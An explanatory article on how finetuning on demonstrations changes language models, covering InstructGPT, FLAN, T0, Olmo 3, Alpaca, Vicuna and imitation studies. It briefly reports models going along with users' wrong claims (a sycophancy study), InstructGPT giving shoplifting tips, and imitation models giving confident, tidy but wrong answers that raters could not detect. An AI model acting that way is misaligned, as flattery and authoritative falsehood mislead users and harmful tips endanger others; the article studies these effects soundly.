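# How finetuning on human demonstrations changes the behaviour of language models

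## From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers make one by training a neural network on a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. This first and longest stage of training produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation, which is often not the case.

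Chatbots and coding assistants are base models that have had further training, called finetuning. The simplest kind uses demonstrations, which are instructions paired with responses that show the desired behaviour. Training on many demonstrations, called instruction finetuning, makes a model answer, edit and mostly do what users ask. It can also narrow the range of answers a model gives to one prompt, change what it states without the knowledge to support it, and alter how much of a user's text it rewrites. Telling which of these effects come from the demonstrations requires knowing what the training does, who wrote the responses, and what other training came before and after.

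### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are mostly whole words but also word fragments and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign "participants" an 8% probability of coming next, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a set length. Since the draw is random, the same prompt can give different outputs.

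Training uses the same prediction. The model receives real text up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The lower the probability of the token that actually came next, the larger the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer at every position.

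The next-token prediction objective does not favour helpful continuations. In ordinary writing, a question is often followed by an answer, but in an exam paper or a questionnaire it is followed by another question. That is why, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a base model may respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

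### One instruction, three continuations

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The output begins with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continues with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is quite a good continuation, because a line that reads like a worksheet item is probably followed by more such items. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a second failure from the same period, in which the model responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" by writing that the small dog crossed the road.

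A few-shot prompt avoids this problem without changing the model's parameters. The user puts some finished examples before the real request. For example, the prompt could start with a request to explain rain to a 6 year old, followed by two simple sentences about clouds, then a request about magnets with its explanation, and end with a request about the moon landing. Given this pattern, the most likely continuation is an explanation of the moon landing, but the most likely text after that is another request. On a forum page started by rpglover64 (2023), *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, the user Jozdien showed base GPT-3 answering questions in a simple "Q:" and "A:" format. A few lines later, the output began to repeat itself and add new questions.

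InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI finetuned on demonstrations and then on people's preferences, needed no examples in its prompt. Its response to the bare moon-landing request starts "People went to the moon". Over a wide range of prompts, labelers paid by Ouyang and colleagues ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, then a version finetuned on demonstrations alone. They ranked the versions with preference training highest.

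With worked examples in the prompt, large recent base models can match instruction-tuned ones on some tasks. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 95.4% of the problems and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 97.9% and 95.8%. A problem counted as solved if any one of twenty sampled answers was right, which probably favours whichever model has the more varied outputs. On another test, Math-500, small models gained a lot from finetuning, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 going from 29.0% to 67.2%.

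### The supervised finetuning loss

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the usual training method for demonstrations. It keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the method earns the word "supervised" because each instruction comes with a response that somebody has set down as the right one. Most developers make one more change and count the loss on the response only. For an instruction x and a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

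L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the loss as a sum over all tokens, multiplying each response token's term by 1 and each instruction token's term by 0. The model still reads the instruction, but its errors in predicting the instruction don't add to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving out the instruction tokens: predicting the user's words wastes training signal, and it can lead a model to memorise prompts. To separate the two parts, developers put each demonstration in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's text ends and the response begins.

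In the French example, the demonstrated response is "Le petit chien", and each word is one token. Suppose the base model gives "Le" a probability of only 0.1 as the first response token, because it is more likely to continue in English. The loss on that token, using natural logarithms, is −log 0.1 = 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22. Suppose also that "petit" after "Le" already had a probability of 0.8, and "chien" after "Le petit" 0.9. These two tokens add 0.22 and 0.11, so the loss for the whole response falls from 2.63 to 0.55. Most of the original loss came from the first word, where the text either becomes an answer or continues in English. In practice, the end marker also counts as a response token, so the finetuned model learns to stop after its answer.

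When the probability of "Le" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the combined probability of all other tokens, including those that would have begun an equally good answer, falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The formula includes only one response per demonstration and gives no credit for alternatives. It also has no term for truth, so training raises the probability of a false sentence in a demonstration just as it would a true one.

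### Who writes the responses

The loss is the same whoever wrote the response, so the model learns to produce whatever the writer put in. Originally, the writers were people. Jurafsky and Martin report that 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 pairs of instructions and responses for part of the multilingual collection Aya. Writing pairs by hand is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to take an existing research data set, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and use a template to turn each entry into an instruction. People made those labels too, but each label is only a word or two, so training on many of them gives a model little practice in writing full replies.

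A developer can also have a model write the responses and train only on those that people approve. Jurafsky and Martin describe a safety data set of this kind. A language model wrote safe replies to harmful requests, researchers checked the replies by hand, and including as few as 500 of these examples in a large instruction data set made the finetuned models substantially less harmful. When the responses come from the model being trained, people can choose only from what it already produces, so training makes the approved responses more likely and adds little new.

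Teacher outputs, which are responses written by another, usually stronger model, now dominate in at least one well-documented case. Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and intermediate models for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2.3 million SFT examples for the version that reasons at length before answering, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. For the version that answers directly, the team replaced older responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Even Aya appears in the reasoning data with responses by DeepSeek R1, so readers can't tell from a data set's name who wrote its answers.

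A model picks up more from a teacher model than the task. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out responses that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Human writers can supply knowledge or judgment that no existing model has, and three thousand of them will differ in ways that two teacher models can't. So a finding about one source of responses may not hold for another. For instance, if a model produces a narrow range of outputs after SFT on teacher responses, the cause could be the method or the teacher.

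### What follows supervised finetuning

SFT is now an early stage of what developers call post-training, and preference training usually comes next. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. Jurafsky and Martin point out that making this judgment doesn't require knowing how to do the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the judgments as a score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. The preferences no longer always come from humans. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. More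 SFT on the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, which they read as a sign of approaching "saturation on learning from imitation". Pairing those same responses with worse ones made them useful for training again.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes last. The model gets problems without example responses to imitate and writes several attempts at each, which a program then checks. For Olmo 3, the program compares a maths result with the known answer, runs code against tests, or checks that a response meets the constraints in an instruction. Each attempt's training signal is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more probable, with a signal of +0.75, and the wrong ones less probable, with a signal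 of −0.25. When all eight are right, or all wrong, the signal is zero, and Ettinger and colleagues drop the group. They also include ordinary chat, where another language model scores the responses because no program can check them.

These stages stack. In the training settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists for a small OLMo 2 model, DPO starts from the final SFT model and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model. Anyone who tests only the released model sees the sum. Because Olmo 3 comes with scores for each stage, one can take the sum apart, here for the 32-billion-parameter version 3.1 that answers directly:

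| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints in instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges chat responses) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The later training stages barely change the IFEval score, but they account for most of the final score on competition maths. On chat quality, DPO adds 27 points and reinforcement learning then removes ten. Crediting demonstrations with the whole difference between the base model and the release would therefore be about right for IFEval but badly wrong for maths and chat quality. The SFT column also combines the effects of two rounds of SFT, because Ettinger and colleagues start SFT for this version from a model that has already had SFT on long reasoning. In a test on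 the 7-billion-parameter model, the earlier round raised scores by 3.3 points on average.

### Instructions in the base model's own training text

The base model is also a weak point in the comparison, because it may already have been trained on instructions and responses. Many developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a shorter run of next-token prediction on selected text. For Olmo 3, this run covers 100 billion tokens. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 1.1% of them come from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an earlier set of instructions and responses, and 5.0% from Flan, a large collection of research tasks in instruction form. The mix also contains reasoning written by other models. In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, with the total number of tokens held constant, including the instruction and reasoning data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its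 maths score from 43.1 to 48.7.

When the Tülu 3 examples kept the chat template's special markers, the resulting base model reproduced them in its output. This broke the automatic scoring, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. The final mix separates instructions from responses with blank lines instead. Olmo 3 Base is still a base model in the usual sense, trained only on next-token prediction, but a good deal of its training text consists of demonstrations. SFT will therefore tend to look less effective on such a model than on one trained only on ordinary web pages.

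Some behaviour that researchers find in finetuned models was already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the components that make a model go along with a user's wrong claim. Nine of the ten most influential components in the finetuned model's later layers were also among the top ten in its base model, as were seven of the ten in the earlier layers. Post-training strengthened the components in the earlier layers, raising their average effect from 0.051 to 0.116, but it didn't build the mechanism from scratch. These results don't establish that the mechanism came from ordinary writing, since the pretraining data may have included the output of assistants.

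For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a "relatively 'clean'" example of writing before alignment. According to the study, newer base models such as Llama or Mistral may have been trained on other models' outputs. Outsiders usually can't check because, as Barolo explains, companies that release a model's parameters seldom release its training text.

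## InstructGPT: finetuning on thirteen thousand demonstrations

OpenAI's InstructGPT study is the clearest early test of what human-written demonstrations do to a base model, because people wrote all the training responses and the base model, GPT-3, predates the spread of chatbot output across the web. Ouyang and colleagues tested both a version finetuned on demonstrations alone, called the SFT model below, and InstructGPT, which also went through RLHF. The models OpenAI sold under the InstructGPT name had slightly different training. Most of the study's famous numbers are for InstructGPT, and the SFT model behaved quite differently on several measures.

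### How OpenAI collected the demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and which of several model outputs was best. They also graded the candidate's own responses to sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate could judge sensitive speech about. They looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but treated these as soft thresholds and made the final choice subjectively.

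These labelers needed instructions to respond to, but OpenAI's customers rarely sent any because GPT-3 didn't reliably follow them. So the labelers wrote the first prompts too. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some matched uses that customers had named when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on these prompts and the labelers' responses, then put it on the Playground, a web page where customers try out models. OpenAI told customers there that it might train on what they typed, and their prompts became the next source of data. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information, took at most 200 prompts from each user, and took test prompts only from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data.

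The SFT training set contained 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by labelers and 1,430 by customers. The number of separate tasks is smaller, because when a labeler wrote one instruction with, say, five worked examples, the researchers turned it into five training examples, each with one of the five as the item to answer and the other four as part of the prompt. The responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens, about a sentence, for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

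Ouyang and colleagues classified the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, the scoring model used in RLHF, by use. Customers had written four fifths of these prompts. The often-quoted breakdown is 45.6% generation (stories, adverts, emails), 12.4% open questions, 11.2% brainstorming, 8.4% chat, 6.6% rewriting, and smaller shares for summarising, classification and other uses. Closed-domain tasks, in which the response should use only information from the prompt, were more common in the demonstrations, at 27% of the SFT training prompts compared with 19% of the reward model's. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of all the instructions as English, and the researchers suspected that the true share was 99% or more.

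### Sixteen epochs and a rising loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data. The validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations held back from training, rose after the first epoch. This normally means that a model has started to memorise its training examples, and many practitioners would stop there. But the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings both kept improving with more epochs. The researchers picked the final model by its reward score because this predicted human ratings better than the validation loss did. Since the reward model was trained on preference judgments, those judgments influenced which version of the SFT model was chosen, even though the SFT model itself was not trained on them.

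Held-out loss can rise without the answers getting worse, because the loss depends on how much probability the model gives the labeler's exact wording, while a rating depends on the text the model produces. Suppose a held-out explanation of the moon landing starts with "Astronauts". After one epoch the model gives that word a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. After sixteen epochs it strongly favours "People" and gives "Astronauts" only 0.05, so the loss on that word rises to 3.00. Someone who reads an answer starting with "People went to the moon" has no reason to rate it lower. Greater confidence might even help, since a model that rarely samples unlikely words has fewer chances to drift off topic.

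*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a related explanation for models in pretraining, whose validation loss rose while their multiple-choice scores kept improving. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, but the score depends only on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones. The gap in probability between right and wrong answers kept widening after the loss began to rise.

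Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found the same split on a larger scale in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on long reasoning examples by other models, each time for 51,200 steps. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 examples gave 39%, though the validation loss rose substantially with the number of epochs. Part of the gain came from finishing more outputs before the length limit, because an unfinished output has no answer to mark. Single-epoch models finished 24% of their outputs, and 32-epoch models finished 89%. Too much repetition can reduce accuracy. A smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, peaked at 29.1% with 8 epochs and was down to 12.4% at 128.

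Other recent work found the loss to be a better guide to quality. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared 220 finetuning results on four business tasks, with a language model judging quality. Among runs that shared a base model, data set and finetuning method and differed only in settings such as the learning rate, a lower loss went with higher quality. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The relation did not hold across model families. Before any finetuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but scored lower. Training beyond about two epochs raised the loss, did not improve judged quality and weakened general instruction following. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of finetuning for code, the loss was again a good guide.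 On the programming test MBPP+, the loss was lowest after the first epoch. The share of problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts was 88.4% after the first and second epochs and 87.2% after the third.

These results may differ because the data did. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, a model revised every training response until it passed one fixed evaluation, and the same evaluation then scored the finetuned models. Forty people writing stories and adverts will word equally good answers in many more ways, so the probability of one particular wording is a poorer measure of quality. This is a guess, as none of these studies varied the consistency of the demonstrations while holding everything else fixed. In any case, a rising validation loss doesn't show that a model's behaviour has got worse, so someone has to look at the outputs to find out.

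### What demonstrations achieved on their own

Labelers ranked the SFT model above GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt and below the models with RLHF. The few-shot prompt had won a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information in 21% of closed-domain tasks, against 41% for GPT-3. These three figures are often quoted, but they don't isolate the effect of demonstrations, because InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, InstructGPT won 73% of the time.

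OpenAI published the SFT model's own scores in the blog post that announced the study, averaged over three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score, 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

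Surprisingly, the first row shows that finetuning on demonstrations cut invented content by four fifths, and that the model with preference training invented more than twice as much as the SFT model. (The 17.2% for InstructGPT doesn't match the paper's 21%, perhaps because the two figures refer to different variants of the RLHF model.) A plausible reason is that the SFT model learned from one-sentence responses, which leave little room to add things that aren't in the source text. The demonstrations also included many closed-domain tasks, so it was trained on thousands of responses that stuck to the text in the prompt.

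TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers 28.4% of the time and the SFT model 51.5%. But GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 25.1% of the time, and the SFT model's 27.1%, so nearly all of the SFT model's additional true answers were uninformative. The gap was wider when the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The SFT model's answers were then true 85.2% of the time, but both true and informative only 20.6% of the time. With the standard prompt, InstructGPT's answers were true 71.2% of the time and both true and informative 68.9% of the time. On this test, demonstrations taught GPT-3 to avoid false statements mostly by saying less, and the large gain in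 informative true answers came with preference training.

Toxicity shows a similar pattern. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations with an automatic tool. At 175 billion parameters and with no further instruction, the SFT model scored 0.211, slightly below GPT-3 (0.231) and InstructGPT (0.234). When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, GPT-3's to 0.285 and the SFT model's to only 0.256. Human raters also found the SFT model's continuations the least toxic, but they rated them the least plausible and preferred them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was producing very short or degenerate text. A low toxicity score may therefore partly reflect a weaker ability to follow instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

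The SFT model looks worst on stereotypes. One test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. An unbiased model should assign them equal probability, which gives a score of 1. GPT-3 scored 0.410, InstructGPT 0.413 and the SFT model 0.241. The researchers cautioned that the score measures how confident a model is in its choice, whichever sentence it favours, and that finetuned models seemed more confident in general. That fits with the finetuning loss, which rewards giving high probability to a single wording.

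Finetuning on demonstrations also lowered scores on some older academic tests. The study calls such losses an "alignment tax" and discusses them as a side effect of RLHF, but some of them appear in the SFT model. On DROP, which requires simple arithmetic based on a paragraph, the SFT model scored 15.8 without examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With worked examples, the loss disappeared (35.3 for GPT-3 and 35.9 for the SFT model), so the SFT model still had the ability and had probably just answered in a form that was not scored as correct. That explanation fits French-to-English translation less well, because the drop was larger with examples (from 39.9 to 35.1) than without them (from 38.9 to 36.9).

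InstructGPT's RLHF stage started from a separate copy of GPT-3, not from the SFT model. That copy was finetuned on the demonstrations for only 2 epochs, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT model was finetuned for 16. Part of any gap between the two models in the table could therefore come from the number of epochs rather than from preference training.

### FLAN and T0: instructions from existing data sets

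Shortly before InstructGPT, two other teams had tested a cheaper source of instruction data, existing research data sets turned into instructions with templates. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) finetuned a 137-billion-parameter model this way and named the result FLAN. To test FLAN on types of task it had not been finetuned on, the team sorted the data sets into clusters by task type and left a whole cluster out of finetuning for each test. For example, they tested whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another after finetuning it on every cluster except the one for that task.

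On these unseen types of task, FLAN without examples in its prompt beat the larger GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 data sets. On six of them it also beat GPT-3 with examples by a large margin. Adding more clusters to the finetuning data helped further. Instructions did little for tasks that already look like finishing a sentence, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. The FLAN team conjectured that instructions are largely redundant there because a base model continues text anyway.

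Small models didn't benefit, and at 8 billion parameters finetuning made results on the unseen tasks worse. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) found that the same kind of training helped its 11-billion-parameter model, T0, and versions with as few as 3 billion. T0 is less than a tenth of FLAN's size, but it did better on two of the shared test sets, about equally well on two and worse on two. The test was also a little harder for T0, because a single model had to handle several unseen types of task, while the FLAN team trained a new model for each. The two teams used different base models, so FLAN's result doesn't establish a minimum size for instruction finetuning and may be specific to its own base model and recipe.

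Ouyang and colleagues then used paying customers' prompts to compare this kind of data with written demonstrations. They finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on almost 900,000 examples from each collection, some 70 times the number of demonstrations, and again chose the best version by reward score. Both models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, and worse than the SFT model. The paper describes them as "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which understates the gap. In direct comparisons with the SFT model, the model trained on FLAN won 29.8% of the time and the one trained on T0 won 26.8%. The SFT model lost to InstructGPT by about the same margin. By this measure, replacing converted data sets with a much smaller number of written demonstrations helped about as much as adding preference training.

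The researchers offered two reasons. First, public data sets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these were only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is difficult to get a wide enough variety of inputs from such data sets. The very short answers in many of them probably mattered as well.

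The comparison did favour the SFT model somewhat. The labelers who judged the outputs belonged to the team that had written the demonstrations, and the test prompts came from the same Playground as some of the training prompts. The second advantage was small, because only 1,430 of the model's training prompts came from customers. Still, the result shows which data suited OpenAI's customers in 2021. The ranking could well have been different on a test made up of classification tasks.

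### Other languages, code and new judges

A model that learns to follow instructions in general should also follow kinds of instruction that its demonstrations hardly cover. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this in languages other than English and in questions about code. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list does in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

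The evidence for this claim is thin. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurs. Even without the finetuning, GPT-3 answered the question about code in roughly half of its attempts. A Swedish version of the frog request produced a story mostly in English that kept the Swedish word for frog, "groda". The training data contained small numbers of prompts in at least 20 languages other than English, so French was rare but not absent. All of the published examples come from InstructGPT, which leaves open whether demonstrations alone would have been enough.

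The claim is more believable because GPT-3 could already write French and read code after pretraining, given a careful prompt, and finetuning only had to make it do so when asked. OpenAI described the whole procedure as one that "unlocks" existing abilities and has little capacity to teach new ones. Training the largest SFT model took about 0.13% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Generalisation also failed for at least one kind of prompt. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers' explanation was that few training prompts contained a false premise.

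To check whether only the people who produced the training data saw an improvement, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same companies. These labelers did not take the screening test and had written and ranked nothing for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. The original labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the new labelers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

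In another check, the researchers split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the groups used for training. Two labelers agree with each other only about 73% of the time, so neither figure could be much higher. This suggests that the labelers' preferences overlap a good deal, at least within a group that one company recruited and instructed.

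### Whose preferences the demonstrations carry

These checks answer only the simplest version of the objection that InstructGPT reflects the tastes of a few dozen contractors. Nearly anyone would rather have an answer than a list of further questions, so almost any judges should prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3. Their agreement on that is little evidence about cases where reasonable people want different things, such as how blunt advice should be or which side of a political question deserves more space. Most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost, so disagreements of this kind mostly went unrecorded.

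Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to a specific group of people, and they don't claim that this group is the right one. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. OpenAI acknowledged a bias towards the cultural values of English-speaking people, which can't mean only Americans, since most of the surveyed labelers weren't American.

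The labelers weren't free to follow their own preferences either. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told labelers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and InstructGPT accordingly gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. For the final evaluation, the researchers instead told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness.

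Customers also influenced the models through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. They had less influence on the SFT model than on InstructGPT, because labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstrations and all the responses. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

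Most of the demonstrations probably left little room for the labelers' values. The labelers tagged about 9% of the SFT training prompts as requests for opinionated content, about 1% as touching on sensitive matters and 0.3%, or around 40 prompts, as requests for a moral judgment. The rest were mostly requests that a Filipino graduate and an American one would probably answer similarly, differing more in tone and length than in substance. But a small number of examples can still set a model's default for all similar prompts. Testing whether these did would require a second SFT model, trained on the same prompts with responses from a different group of people, and the study has no such comparison.

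## Imitating ChatGPT, and how instruction following is measured

OpenAI paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations. In early 2023, university researchers generated demonstrations much more cheaply with OpenAI's own models, at about a cent for an instruction and a response. Small base models finetuned on these outputs became chatbots that people rated almost as highly as ChatGPT, but they did no better on tests of factual knowledge than before finetuning. The two results conflict because the common ways of measuring instruction following mostly miss different things.

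### Alpaca and Vicuna

Both of the best-known imitation models started from LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began *Alpaca* with 175 instructions and responses written by people. They prompted text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold, with some of these to generate more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Finetuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

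Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's responses with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. These 179 comparisons are too few to distinguish a tie from a win rate of, say, 56%. The test instructions were also mostly everyday tasks, such as writing emails. The team noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

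LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) trained a model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so people wrote the instructions and ChatGPT wrote the responses. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, giving each answer a mark out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which led to the claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality". The asterisk pointed to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

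The 92% score overstates how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT, because GPT-4 rarely gave low marks. Even the LLaMA base model got 74% of Vicuna's points when GPT-4 compared the two. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model GPT-4 compared it with.

### What more imitation data did

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models trained to imitate ChatGPT had matched it. They finetuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Their main data set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform.

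About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added imitation data, but kept rising with the size of the base model.

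On standard tests, the broad imitation data didn't help at all. The researchers used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer). Accuracy stayed flat or fell on every one. These are the scores on Natural Questions without examples in the prompt, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
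|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The last row shows that narrow imitation could work. For this version, the researchers gave ChatGPT a few questions from the benchmark's validation set and asked for similar ones. The 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one behaviour is much more feasible than copying everything a model can do.

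I doubt that those 6,000 examples taught LLaMA many of the facts in the test.

The scoring requires an exact match with a short reference answer. A model that has learned to chat can therefore lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form, while a model trained on 6,000 short answers has learned to use the expected form. Format may explain part of both the fall and the rise in scores, but it can't explain why the broad data also failed to help with programming.

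A better base model helped because it had more knowledge to draw on. After the same broad finetuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 5 points higher than the 7-billion one. The finetuning had lowered their scores by 5 and 7 points, respectively. Pretraining had used about a trillion tokens, and even the largest imitation set was 0.015% of that. ChatGPT users' conversations cover very few of the facts that a model might need later. Like OpenAI with InstructGPT, Gudibande and colleagues thought that finetuning mainly brings out what a model already knows.

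### Why people saw near parity

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time, so the imitation model had little room to improve on this measure. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's.

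In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but they look equally tidy to a crowdworker who doesn't know the subject. The researchers also left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably, which probably made the gap between the models look even smaller.

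The raters were partly right, because base LLaMA often ignored the instruction, while the imitation models stayed on task and produced less toxic text. Human raters are good at detecting that kind of improvement, but they are less reliable on anything they would have to look up. This is also true of OpenAI's trained labelers, to a lesser extent.

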